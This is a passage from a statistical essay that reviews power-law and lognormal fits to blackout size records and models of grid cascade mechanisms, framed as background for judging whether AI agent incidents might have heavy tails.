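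Grouping incidents by shared cause reduces the dependence between records but may not remove it. The analyst can then resample whole groups, such as all incidents involving one model. Baquero and Menezes likewise resampled whole Bitcoin transactions because several amounts can come from one transaction.

### When "heavy-tailed" is enough

For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether a tail is a power law or a lognormal. Suppose the insurer with ten losses pays at most $10 million per claim. Its average payment is $4.85 million, or $4.28 million without the largest loss, and any shape that fits the data up to $10 million will give a similar figure. Clauset and colleagues mention network engineers, who may only need to know that very large loads are fairly common. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) tests only for a heavy tail because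 similar heavy-tailed distributions typically fit almost equally well.

The exact shape matters when a decision depends on losses larger than any on record. In the lognormal example given earlier, 1 loss in 3,600 exceeds a thousand times the median. Under a power law that matches that lognormal at ten and a hundred times the median, the figure is 1 in 1,100. The chance of a loss exceeding ten thousand times the median is about 1 in 485,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 13,000 under the power law. A few hundred records would rarely include even one loss above a thousand times the median, so they could hardly show which curve was right.

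An analyst who cannot tell the two shapes apart should report results under both. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, could not separate them in cyber insurance claims and continued with the power law alone because they wanted a worst case. That choice is defensible for a stress test, but it doesn't show which shape is more likely.

The shape can also help explain why large incidents happen. Losses that result from multiplying many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, while some models of cascades produce power laws. When statistical tests cannot distinguish the two, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which mechanism is more plausible.

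## What blackout records show

Many researchers have fitted tails to blackout records, and nearly all of them found a heavy tail. They agree much less about the value of α, and the tests often cannot distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

### The first 15 years of North American records

Most of the early evidence comes from the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) analyzes 427 North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998. The data come from a North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) list that covers only large failures. Utilities had to report a blackout if, for example, it cut off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour.

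They measured size in three ways: the power lost, the number of customers affected, and the energy not delivered, estimated as the power lost multiplied by the restoration time. On all three measures the tail was close to a power law. An earlier version of the analysis, *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2001), gave density exponents between 1.3 and 2, which puts α between 0.3 and 1.0. These figures are rough because they come from binned histograms, the method that did badly when Clauset and colleagues tried it on artificial data. Taken at face value, they imply an infinite mean on every measure.

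Bad weather contributed to 212 of the 427 blackouts. Excluding these did not visibly change the size distribution, so bad weather alone does not explain the heavy tail.

The "self-organized criticality" in both titles is the hypothesis that a system's own slow changes keep it near a point where failures of every size occur. Blackouts in such a system should be correlated over time, so Carreras and colleagues also tested for this. They kept a running total of blackout sizes and measured how widely it ranged over periods of 100 to 3,000 days. If blackouts are independent, this range grows roughly as the length of the period to the power 0.5. The power is called the Hurst exponent, and a value above 0.5 means that bad periods tend to follow bad periods, even years apart. The 2001 version gives exponents between 0.53 and 0.59 for the three size measures. At 0.59, the range grows by a factor of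 3.9 when the period is ten times as long, compared with 3.2 for independent blackouts.

That is a moderate correlation at most, and it looked weaker in the west of the continent once later data were added. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) extended the records to 2006 and found exponents of 0.60 and 0.62 in the east but only 0.46 and 0.53 in the west. The times between blackouts were consistent with random triggers whose frequency changed slowly. The standard fits treat blackouts as independent, which is therefore probably a fair approximation.

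### Why large blackouts dominate the damage

In their 2016 study, Carreras and colleagues also improved the estimates of α. They used the method of Clauset and colleagues and fitted the Eastern and Western interconnections, the two largest grids in North America, both separately and together. Before fitting, they corrected the sizes of four of the largest Western blackouts, because utilities have to file their NERC reports soon after a blackout and later accounts gave larger losses.

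For power lost, α was 0.98 ± 0.10 in the West, and the power law passed the simulation test (p = 0.68). In the East, α was 0.82 ± 0.06, but the power law failed the test (p = 0.04). Carreras and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a shortage of large blackouts. That explanation is doubtful, because a shortage of data usually makes a power law harder to reject, and the Eastern tail contained 204 blackouts, twice as many as the Western tail. When they measured size by customers affected, the power law passed in both regions.

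They then used the Western records to compare the total damage from medium blackouts, which lose 100 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), with that from large ones, which lose more. Good cost data did not exist, so they assumed that cost is proportional to the power lost times the duration, and that duration grows with the square root of the power lost. Under these assumptions, a blackout ten times as large costs about 32 times as much. They estimated that large blackouts did about 12 times as much total damage as medium ones, although only 26% of the blackouts above 100 MW were large.

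The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If cost is proportional to the power lost, large blackouts did less than three times as much damage as medium ones. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole Western grid to the records raises the ratio from 12 to 55. Large blackouts did more damage in every version of the calculation, but we can't tell from the records how much more.

The average size of a blackout is also hard to estimate. The West had 111 blackouts above 100 MW in 22 years, or about five a year, with a mean of roughly 1,500 MW. Carreras and colleagues simulated many more years by drawing blackouts at random from a curve fitted to these records. The average for a single year came within 500 MW of the true mean only 15% of the time, and two-thirds of the simulated years had an average below 1,000 MW. Even a ten-year average came within 500 MW only about half the time. The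 real variation may well be larger, because the simulation assigned almost no probability to blackouts bigger than the largest on record.

### Conflicting estimates from US customer counts

For customers affected, the 2016 study found α = 0.82 ± 0.05 across North America, which implies an infinite mean if the power law has no upper limit. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) found α = 1.31 ± 0.08 in US government records for 2002 to 2018, which implies a finite mean. Of the 1,341 blackouts with a usable customer count, 448 were above the paper's threshold of 140,000 customers and were used for the estimate. The simulation test did not reject the power law (p = 0.32).

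The two estimates differ by about five standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Nesti and colleagues write that modern methods "clearly indicate a finite mean blackout size" and cite the 2016 study in support, but all of that study's estimates of α for customers are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. The grid or the reporting may have changed between the two periods. The threshold may also matter, since α may be higher when only larger blackouts are included. The 2016 study included blackouts down to 90,000 customers, while Clauset and colleagues used a threshold of 230,000 and got a higher estimate of 1.3, but their margin of 0.3 is too wide to settle the matter. If α does rise with the threshold, the tail is not a pure power law.

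Blackout sizes also seem to depend on the time of day. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (Biswas and Goehring, 2018) fitted 1,193 US blackouts from 2002 to 2016 and found α = 1.30 overall, but 1.15 during the day and 1.78 at night. With those values, about 1 in 14 daytime blackouts is more than ten times the threshold size, compared with 1 in 60 at night. α was also lower in the months of peak summer demand (1.22) than in the rest of the year (1.74).

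Biswas and Goehring fitted straight lines to binned data, and their margins of error are too small. By the usual formula, a margin of 0.02 around 1.78 would require about 7,900 blackouts, several times as many as they had. The difference between day and night is probably still real, because it would be about three standard errors even with only 100 blackouts in each group. In that case, the national figure of 1.30 is an average over conditions with different tails, and would change if more blackouts happened at night.

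### Europe and other countries

Rosas-Casals and Solé took their European data from monthly statistics on major failures in 24 countries between 2002 and 2008. They found α = 0.7 ± 0.1 for energy not supplied, 1.1 ± 0.2 for power lost and 0.69 ± 0.07 for restoration time. The power law passed the simulation test on all three measures. One event accounted for nearly half of the energy not supplied across 690 events.

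The power law fitted clearly better than an exponential on every measure. It did not fit clearly better or worse than a lognormal or a stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law but can fall more slowly than an exponential. The p-values for these comparisons were between 0.64 and 0.75, so the results do not support Rosas-Casals and Solé's claim that they could rule out both alternatives. For restoration time, a truncated power law fitted somewhat better than a pure one (p = 0.06). The longest restoration on record lasted exactly 31 days, so the monthly format of the statistics may have cut off the tail.

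Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. The review *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) lists density exponents equivalent to α between 0.6 and 0.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. Dobson and colleagues thought the similarity might point to something universal about power grids. Rosas-Casals and Solé thought the plots alone were enough to dismiss the Swedish and Chinese fits, and that the Norwegian study did not explain its method clearly.

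### The cost of large events at five US utilities

More recent work covers distribution systems, the local lines that bring power to homes and businesses. In a 2025 study of five utilities in the Northeast and Midwest, Ahmad and Dobson grouped outages into events and estimated the cost of each. They multiplied the customer hours lost by an average hourly cost of $228 to $370, depending on the utility, and divided by the number of customers served. They counted the costliest 10% of events as large, or 5% at one mainly urban utility.

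The estimates of α were 0.73, 0.75, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.47, with the highest at the urban utility. Costs varied enormously even among the large events. At one utility, the threshold for a large event was $1.05 per customer served, and the worst event cost $5,063 per customer.

Nobody can estimate the mean cost of a large event from such records, as the utility with α = 0.75 shows. Its fitted curve has an infinite mean if costs have no ceiling, and a mean of about $120 per customer if the ceiling is a month-long total blackout. But about 70% of that $120 comes from events costlier than the worst one in the utility's 11 years of records. An average of the recorded costs leaves those events out and will jump when one happens.

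Ahmad and Dobson therefore replace the mean with the Average Log Event Cost (ALEC):

ALEC = (1/n) Σ log₁₀ c_i

Here n is the number of large events and the c_i are their costs per customer served. An ALEC of 2 means large events typically cost around $100 (10²) per customer. At the utility with α = 0.75, ALEC is 0.96, or about $9 per customer.

The logarithm works because it turns a power law into an exponential distribution, whose mean and variance are finite for every α. It also links ALEC directly to the tail index:

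ALEC = log₁₀ c_large + 1/(α ln 10)

where c_large is the cost at which an event counts as large. Once that threshold is fixed, ALEC and α contain the same information, and a heavier tail gives a higher ALEC.

The relative standard error of ALEC was 3% to 9% at the five utilities. The relative standard error of the mean was 66% to 170% if costs follow a power law with a ceiling, and 13% to 153% if they follow a lognormal with the same ceiling.

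The relative error of a logarithm depends on the currency unit, so this comparison is not quite fair. Counting in cents would add 2 to every ALEC and make its relative error look smaller. Converting back to dollars gives a fairer comparison. At the utility with α = 0.75, the typical cost of $9 is then uncertain by about 7% and the mean by about 105%, so ALEC is still much more precise.

ALEC is useful for tracking whether large events are getting worse, but it cannot replace the mean in a budget. At this utility, multiplying the number of large events by $9 would understate the expected total by a factor of about 13.

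### Customer minutes and numbers of outages

In February 2026, Ahmad and Dobson applied the same idea to customer minutes lost. They divided each event's size by the threshold before taking the logarithm, which solves the problem with units, and summed the results into a yearly index. Estimating this index with a standard error of 10% takes 1.5 to 5 years of records, depending on the utility. An index without the logarithm would need roughly 450 to 5,000 years of records for the same precision if the tail is a power law with a ceiling. For the urban utility, the requirement falls from 450 years to about 20 if the tail is lognormal instead.

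The tests did not establish whether the power law or the lognormal is the right shape. The simulation test rejected the power law at two of the five utilities and the lognormal at the urban one, and a direct comparison favoured neither. Ahmad and Dobson kept the power law because it is simpler and more conservative.

In a March 2026 paper, Ahmad and Dobson measured an event's size by its number of outages, N. They averaged ln(N/(N_L − 0.5)), where N_L is the smallest number of outages that counts as large. They subtracted 0.5 because outages come in whole numbers. For one Northeastern utility, the average was 0.769, and its inverse is the α of 1.3 quoted earlier. Initial estimates of α for four other US distribution systems ranged from 1.0 to 1.6.

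Customer minutes at the same Northeastern utility have α = 0.83. The gap between the two exponents would arise if customer minutes grew roughly as the number of outages to the power 1.6. This is plausible because crews take longer to restore power after a big storm.

Taking the logarithm also helps less when event size is measured by the number of outages. Estimating a yearly index with a standard error of 10% takes about 2 years of records with the logarithm and 12 without it. The tail is lighter, and Ahmad and Dobson put the upper limit on event size at 5,000 outages, only about three times the largest event on record.

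Large events were more common in summer at this utility, with about 56 a year between June and September and 37 in the other eight months, but the season had little effect on α. The tail was slightly heavier outside the summer (α = 1.23) than during it (α = 1.36), though the difference is within the margin of error. Biswas and Goehring found a heavier tail in summer nationally.

### The estimates side by side

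All values in this table are exponents of the exceedance curve.

| Records | Measure of size | α | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy, power and customers | 0.3 to 1.0 | Carreras and colleagues, 2001 |
| North America, 1984–2002 | Power lost | 1.0 | Weron and Simonsen |
| United States, 1984–2002 | Customers affected | 1.3 ± 0.3 | Clauset and colleagues |
| North America, 1984–2006 | Power lost | 1.16 ± 0.10 (West 0.98, East 0.82) | Carreras and colleagues, 2016 |
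| North America, 1984–2006 | Customers affected | 0.82 ± 0.05 (West 0.92, East 0.84) | Carreras and colleagues, 2016 |
| United States, 2002–2018 | Customers affected | 1.31 ± 0.08 | Nesti and colleagues |
| United States, 2002–2016 | Customers affected | 1.30 (day 1.15, night 1.78) | Biswas and Goehring |
| Europe, 2002–2008 | Energy not supplied | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Rosas-Casals and Solé |
| Europe, 2002–2008 | Power lost | 1.1 ± 0.2 | Rosas-Casals and Solé |
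| Europe, 2002–2008 | Restoration time | 0.69 ± 0.07 | Rosas-Casals and Solé |
| Sweden and New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 0.6 | Dobson and colleagues |
| Norway | Power lost | 0.7 | Dobson and colleagues |
| China | Energy; power | 0.8; 0.9 | Dobson and colleagues |
| Five US distribution utilities | Cost per customer | 0.73 to 1.47 | Ahmad and Dobson, 2025 |
| Five US distribution utilities | Customer minutes | 0.71 to 1.44 | Ahmad and Dobson, February 2026 |
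| Five US distribution systems | Number of outages | 1.0 to 1.6 | Ahmad and Dobson, March 2026 |

The rows are not independent. Several studies of North America used much the same NERC list, and the costs at the five utilities are customer hours multiplied by a constant. Even so, the heavy tail appears on several continents, in transmission and distribution, and on every measure of size. Every estimate is below 2, so the variance would be infinite if the power law had no upper limit.

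The evidence for a pure power law is much weaker. The power law failed the simulation test for power lost in the East and for customer minutes at two utilities. When researchers compared it with a lognormal, they usually could not tell from the data which fit better.

Blackouts also don't share a single exponent α. Differences in method could explain some of the variation, but not the differences among the five utilities, because Ahmad and Dobson used the same method and measure for all of them. For cost, the 95% range for α is 0.65 to 0.82 at one utility and 1.3 to 1.6 at another. Someone who expects AI incidents to resemble blackouts has good reason to expect a heavy tail, but no reason to assume a particular value of α.

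### The ceiling on blackout size

Carreras and colleagues put the largest possible blackout in the Western interconnection at about 150,000 MW, five times the largest on record there (30,390 MW). The records therefore don't show the shape of the curve near the maximum. Blackouts of nearly the whole grid may be too rare to have happened yet, or they may be far less likely than the power law implies.

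However, the power law cannot hold at every size. The fit for the West has α = 0.98 above a threshold of 260 MW, which 102 blackouts exceeded in 22 years. If the fit had no upper limit, it would predict a blackout larger than the entire Western grid about once every 110 years.

The ceiling for the distribution utilities is largely a guess. It is set at a total blackout lasting a month, or 43,830 minutes per customer, while the worst events on record ranged from 16 minutes per customer at the urban utility to 820 at another. Raising the ceiling from one month to two would add about 20% to the mean size of a large event at the utility with α = 0.75, even with the same records.

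## Why blackouts may have heavy tails

Blackout records show that sizes have a heavy tail, but not why. Engineers and physicists have proposed several causes, including chains of failures on a grid that runs close to its limits, how utilities ration protection, and the uneven sizes of cities. Blackouts are a useful guide to AI agent incidents only if agents share the mechanism. The cause also matters for the grid, because extra capacity would prevent the largest blackouts under some explanations but not others.

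### How one failure leads to another

When a transmission line carries more power than its limit, protective equipment disconnects it, and the power shifts to other lines. Some of those lines may exceed their limits and fail too. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes a slower way for a line to fail, in which an overloaded line heats up and stretches until it touches the ground or a tree.

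When one line fails, the flow of power changes throughout the network, so the next line to fail may be far away. A hidden fault in protective equipment can also disconnect a healthy line when a nearby one fails. Dobson and colleagues point out that all these effects are stronger when the grid is heavily loaded. There is more power to reroute when a busy line fails, and the other lines have less spare capacity to carry it. In August 2003, a cascade in the north-east of North America cut off 50 million people across eight US states and two Canadian provinces.

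Very large blackouts would almost never happen if power lines failed independently. If ten lines each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing together would be 1 in 10²⁰. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, so the chance can be far higher.

### The branching model

The simplest model of a cascade ignores the layout of the grid. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is the branching ratio, λ. One initial failure causes λ others on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. The mean size of a cascade, counting the first failure, is therefore

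1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), for λ < 1

Dobson and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the chance that a cascade has exactly s failures, when s is fairly large:

P(S = s) ≈ C · s^(−3/2) · e^(−s/s₀), where s₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

C is a constant. For sizes well below s₀, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly a power law. Beyond s₀, the exponential factor takes over and larger cascades quickly become very rare. These figures follow from the formulas for a single initial failure:

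| Branching ratio λ | Mean size | Cutoff s₀ | Chance of 1,000 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | effectively zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 190 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | none | 1 in 40 |

Close to λ = 1, halving the distance between λ and 1 doubles the mean size but quadruples the cutoff.

At λ = 1, the critical point, the cutoff disappears and only the power law remains. The density has exponent 3/2, so α is 0.5. The number of failures still spreading then rises and falls like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the cascade ends when it reaches zero. Most cascades end quickly, but a few last for a very long time. Above λ = 1, the number of spreading failures grows on average. At λ = 1.1, about 18% of cascades that start from one failure keep growing until they run out of components.

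The same exponent appears at the critical point for a very wide range of branching processes, so Dobson and colleagues suggested that it might be characteristic of this type of cascade. However, most measured values of α for blackouts are higher, roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The model counts failed components, whereas the records measure lost power or customers. This difference may contribute to the gap but doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, because three more detailed grid simulations that measured lost power or energy also gave values of only 0.5 to 0.6.

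Real cascades also look far from critical on average. The cascades of transmission line outages described earlier averaged about 1.6 outages. If λ were the same at every stage of every cascade, that average would imply λ ≈ 0.4 and a cutoff of about three outages. A grid could still produce huge cascades if λ is much higher on its worst days, or if λ rises as a cascade weakens the grid.

### How load determines the branching ratio

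The branching model takes λ as given, whereas CASCADE, a model by Dobson and colleagues, derives it from how heavily loaded the system is. The system has many identical components, each with a random starting load that is equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. A disturbance adds a little load to every component, and any component whose load exceeds the limit fails. Each failure adds a fixed amount of load to each of the others, which may push more of them over the limit.

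The paper's example has 1,000 components with a limit of 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to every other component's load. If the average starting load is 0.6, the loads are spread between 0.2 and 1, a range of 0.8. A failure then brings down any component that was within 0.0004 of the limit. On average there are 1,000 × 0.0004 / 0.8 = 0.5 of these, so λ is 0.5. Raising the average load to 0.8 halves the range, to between 0.6 and 1, and λ becomes 1. At an average load of 0.9, λ is 2.

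At an average load of 0.6, the distribution of cascade sizes has a roughly exponential tail. At 0.8, the critical point, it follows a power law over a long range of sizes, with α ≈ 0.4. At 0.9, a load only one-eighth higher, 80% of disturbances bring down all 1,000 components, 14% cause no failures, and none cause cascades of intermediate size.

CASCADE leaves out the network, and every failure affects all components equally. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, examined how much the power law depends on such simplifications. They allowed any distribution of spare capacity and many rules for how load increases after a failure. In a critical system of N lines, the chance that at least k lines fail is approximately

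P(at least k failures) ≈ V · √(1 − k/N) · k^(−1/2)

where V is a constant. The power law, again with α = 0.5, survives small changes to the assumptions, and the factor √(1 − k/N) reduces the chance of cascades that approach the size of the whole system.

The power law is more fragile when the surviving lines share the load of the failed ones. Each failure then adds more load to each surviving line than the one before, because fewer lines remain, and a system that starts at the critical point moves past it. Sloothaak and colleagues show that the power law then generally holds for cascades much smaller than √N, where N is the number of lines. In a grid of 10,000 lines, that means cascades of well under 100 lines.

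### How a grid might reach a critical point

These models produce a power law only near one particular load, which raises the question of why a real grid would operate near that load. Dobson and colleagues answer this question with a blackout model called OPA, which includes a network and simplified power-flow physics.

A simulated blackout starts with random line failures. The program calculates the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the generators and lines, with a heavy penalty for cutting off customers. Each line at its limit then fails with a fixed probability. The program repeats these two steps until no more lines fail. The size of the blackout is the demand the grid could not serve.

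In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) first ran OPA on fixed networks while raising demand. On an artificial network with 382 nodes, they found two critical points. The first came when demand reached the total generating capacity and the grid had to start cutting customers off. The second came at 1.45 times that capacity, when several lines reached their limits together and many failed. Blackout sizes near such points can have power-law tails. In a less regular network, the second point would split into several, because lines would reach their limits at different levels of demand.

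The full version of OPA adds a second, much slower time scale. A cascade ends within a day, but demand grows over years, at about 2% a year when Dobson and colleagues were writing. OPA increases demand slightly each day. After a blackout, it slightly raises the limits of the lines involved, and it adds generation when spare capacity becomes too small.

Growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity, and upgrades made in response to blackouts add capacity back. While a grid has plenty of spare capacity, it has few blackouts and gets few upgrades, so its load moves closer to its limits. Blackouts then become more frequent and prompt more upgrades. In one simulation, lines settled at an average load of about 70% of their limits. The simulated blackout sizes followed a power law over part of their range, similar to the one in the North American records, although nobody had set the load to a critical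 value.

This is self-organised criticality, and the standard illustration is a sandpile. Grains falling one at a time steepen the pile until it begins to avalanche, and avalanches of all sizes then keep the slope roughly constant. Growing demand corresponds to the falling grains, and blackouts and the upgrades that follow them correspond to the avalanches.

In the OPA model, such feedback can produce a power law, depending on the rules for upgrades. The power law appeared when generation kept pace suitably with the lines and with demand. Kornbluth and colleagues report that blackout sizes in a later simulation of a self-organising grid, by Ren, Dobson and Carreras, eventually settled into an exponential distribution. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to this kind of equilibrium.

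### When preventing small blackouts causes large ones

Dobson and colleagues used OPA to test what happens when operators get better at handling minor trouble. On a standard 118-node test network, they kept overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small cascades became less common, as expected, but once the grid had adjusted over the long run, large cascades were more common than before.

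The likely reason is that OPA adds capacity to lines after they are involved in a blackout. Fewer small blackouts lead to fewer upgrades, so growing demand leaves less spare capacity when ten or more lines are overloaded. Dobson and colleagues compare this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets brush build up, so a fire that escapes can become enormous.

The paper's introduction calls this the effect of an "upgrade", but the simulation suppressed small failures without adding capacity, which is closer to better emergency operation. The result is a reason not to judge a safety measure by the number of small incidents it prevents, but it is not evidence that building more lines makes large blackouts more likely.

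### Cascades that stay tiny or become enormous

Other simulations give a distribution with two humps. Most cascades are tiny, a few destroy a large part of the network, and almost none are in between. Kornbluth and colleagues studied when this happens, using simulated grids and a simpler model by Motter and Lai. In the simpler model, every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed percentage of that load, called the tolerance. When a node fails, the traffic that passed through it takes new routes and may overload other nodes.

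With a low tolerance, the Motter–Lai model produced a distribution of cascade sizes with two humps. With a higher tolerance, the hump of huge cascades disappeared and the sizes followed a power law with an exponential cutoff. In one sparse network, this change happened at tolerances between 10% and 20%. A simplified model of the western US grid behaved similarly but needed far more spare capacity. When all overloaded lines failed at once, the power law appeared only if lines could carry more than twice their normal flow. When only the most overloaded line failed at each step, 1.8 times the normal flow was enough, because one failure sometimes reduces the load on other lines.

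Kornbluth and colleagues also tested the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single line, the standard requirement for real grids. They removed two lines at random, and in about 97% of trials no other line was overloaded. The rule made cascades much rarer, but large ones still occurred occasionally in most of the networks. In the western US model, a typical large cascade took out about 6% of lines when lines failed one at a time and 40% when they failed together.

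The size distribution of recorded blackouts has no second hump, but this is weak evidence against one, because blackouts of nearly a whole grid may be too rare to have appeared in the records yet.

Kornbluth and colleagues think real grids are probably close to a critical point, but they doubt that self-organised criticality is the reason. They suggest that utilities compromise between risk and price, paying for enough protection to bring λ below 1 and avoid a collapse of the whole system, but keeping λ close to 1 to save money. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from blackout sizes alone. If utilities are choosing this compromise, though, regulators could change it by requiring more protection.

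### City sizes

A grid may not need to be near a critical point to have heavy-tailed blackout sizes. Nesti and colleagues argue that blackout sizes have a power-law tail because city sizes do. They found α = 1.37 ± 0.08 for the 580 US cities with more than about 52,500 people, close to their estimate of 1.31 for blackouts.

In their model, line failures split the grid into separate islands, and at least one island has too little power. The shortfall is proportional to that island's population. When city populations follow a power law, a very large island population nearly always comes from one very large city, so blackout sizes have the same α as city sizes. Planners build bigger lines to bigger cities, so making the largest city ten times larger makes the shortfall ten times larger without changing which lines fail.

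Simulations support part of this argument. When Nesti and colleagues replaced the power-law distribution of city sizes with a uniform one, the heavy tail disappeared. In a model of the German grid, 90% to 98% of blackouts, depending on line loading, involved only one disconnection, whereas large cascades in a branching process build up from many small failures. But the German model did not produce a power law for blackout sizes. It had fewer than 600 nodes, and Nesti and colleagues estimate that a grid with fixed cities needs around 10,000 for the tail to appear.

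The comparison to real blackouts also has problems. In the formula for very large blackouts, the shortfall cannot exceed the demand of the largest city, yet the 2003 blackout cut off 50 million people, several times the population of New York City. The theory also doesn't explain why blackouts have a heavier tail by day than by night, since cities keep the same populations. The close match between the two exponents depends on which records are used, because the earlier North American estimate for customers was 0.82. Uneven city sizes probably explain only part of the tail.

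### Design trade-offs

Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance explains heavy tails as a result of good design with a limited budget. Engineers put most of their protection where failures are common, so rare failures do more damage when they happen.

A short calculation shows how this can produce a power law. Suppose failures in region i have probability p_i and size c/r_i, where r_i is the amount of protection there and c is a constant. With a fixed total amount of protection, the engineers minimise the expected damage, Σ p_i c/r_i, by making r_i proportional to √p_i. A region where failures are 100 times rarer than in another therefore gets a tenth of the protection, and its failures are ten times larger. The probability of a failure is thus inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the possible sizes are evenly spread, the density exponent is 2 and α is 1.

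Stubna and Fowler applied the theory to North American blackouts. They assumed that blackouts spread along a single dimension, which gives the inverse relation between size and protection and fixes the exponent at 1. Dobson and colleagues report that the model could fit both the power lost and the number of customers affected, and that it fitted better when some resources were misallocated, but Hartmann and colleagues report that it agreed closely only for power lost.

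An exponent of 1 matches the blackout records better than the 0.5 of critical branching, but the model had two adjustable parameters, so a good fit is only modest support for it. Its assumption of a single dimension is also doubtful, because Hartmann and colleagues put the effective dimension of high-voltage networks above 2.

### Evidence from the timing of failures

Several theories produce similar size distributions, so researchers have looked at when failures happen. Weron and Simonsen used timing to question the sandpile analogy. If blackouts were triggered at random at a constant rate, the waiting times between them would follow an exponential distribution. Between 1984 and 1998 the average wait was 12.6 days, but the longest was 252 days. With exponential waiting times, the chance of a wait that long among the 435 blackouts would be about one in a million. Blackouts were also seasonal,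 with about 30% in July and August, compared with 17% if they were spread evenly.

This is strong evidence against a constant rate, but the grid could still be near a critical point. Storms and heatwaves could determine when cascades start, while the grid's spare capacity determines how far they spread. Missing reports could also explain some long gaps, since Weron and Simonsen were unsure how complete the records were.

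Hartmann and colleagues tried to distinguish self-organised criticality from highly optimised tolerance by looking for long-term correlations, which are expected in a self-organising system but need not result from optimised design. Using records of component failures from Europe and North America, they measured how much of the variation in the number of outages came from slow changes and how much from fast ones.

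Over short periods the outages looked random, but over long periods they were correlated. Hartmann and colleagues took this as a sign of self-organised criticality. The durations of outages showed almost no correlation, except in Italian data that recorded times only to the hour, so the researchers favoured highly optimised tolerance as the explanation for durations. On this view, utilities station repair crews where outages are common, so even a trivial fault in a remote place can take a long time to fix.

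We can infer little about large blackouts from these results, because the study excluded blackouts by design and covered only failures of individual components. Seasons and weather can make outages more common for months at a time without any critical point. The correlations in the number of outages were also mostly steeper than those of standard sandpile models.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

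On 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in a cascade that spread through high voltage instead of overloaded lines. Most of these models do not cover this kind of cascade. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing reactive power that day, and protective equipment disconnected plants when the voltage became too high. Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* that each disconnection removed some absorption and raised the voltage at other plants. The first large plant group to disconnect had been generating 355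 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the first 355 MW disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance, which normally helps in a power shortage but could not stop a cascade of high voltage.

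Lightly loaded lines worsened the blackout in Spain because they consume less reactive power and so let the voltage rise. Operators had earlier connected extra lines and reduced exports, which calmed oscillations in the grid but also raised the voltage. In load-transfer models, the danger comes from heavily loaded lines instead. OPA could not reproduce the Spanish cascade because its simplified physics keeps the voltage the same everywhere.

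The branching model still broadly applies, because each disconnection made others more likely, whatever the mechanism. CASCADE might also work if voltage replaced load, with each disconnection bringing the remaining plants closer to a threshold. A single blackout can't show what size distribution such cascades would have, but this one spread across almost the entire system within half a minute of the first large disconnection, which is how cascades in the second hump behave.

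### What each explanation predicts if capacity is added

Suppose utilities raise the limits of their lines while demand continues to grow. The explanations predict different effects on the largest blackouts:

| Explanation | Soon after the upgrade | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Branching or CASCADE with a fixed load | λ falls and the tail cuts off at a smaller size | The same, because the load is fixed |
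| Self-organised criticality | λ falls | Demand uses up the extra capacity and the power law returns |
| Compromise between risk and price | λ falls | The benefit lasts only if utilities keep the extra margin |
| Two-humped cascades | Cascades across the whole system become rarer | With enough protection, a power law with a cutoff replaces the second hump |
| City sizes | Large blackouts become somewhat rarer, with the same α | The same, unless loads catch up |
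| Highly optimised tolerance | Blackouts become smaller, with the same α | The same, if utilities keep protection in proportion to demand |

The two models can give very different estimates of how much it helps to run a grid further below its limits. In the CASCADE example, cutting the average load by 2.5% lowers λ from 0.99 to 0.9. In a grid large enough for the branching formula to hold, that makes cascades of 1,000 or more failures over 1,000 times rarer. In the city-size model, running lines 10% further below their limits makes large blackouts only about 13% rarer, unless it also changes which lines fail. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest spending more on local generation and storage, which would help people cope with a blackout.

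Under highly optimised tolerance, doubling the total protection halves the size of every blackout and, with α = 1, halves the number of blackouts above any given size. This holds only for causes the engineers planned for. Extra line capacity would not have directly addressed the high voltage in Spain, and new lines could have made it worse unless they came with voltage-control equipment.

Comparing α before and after a major expansion could help rule out some of these explanations, but it would take a long time. With α near 1 and 100 large blackouts in each period, only a change of about 0.3 or more would be distinguishable from chance. The western North American grid had about 100 large blackouts in 22 years.

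## Checking whether AI agents share the mechanisms

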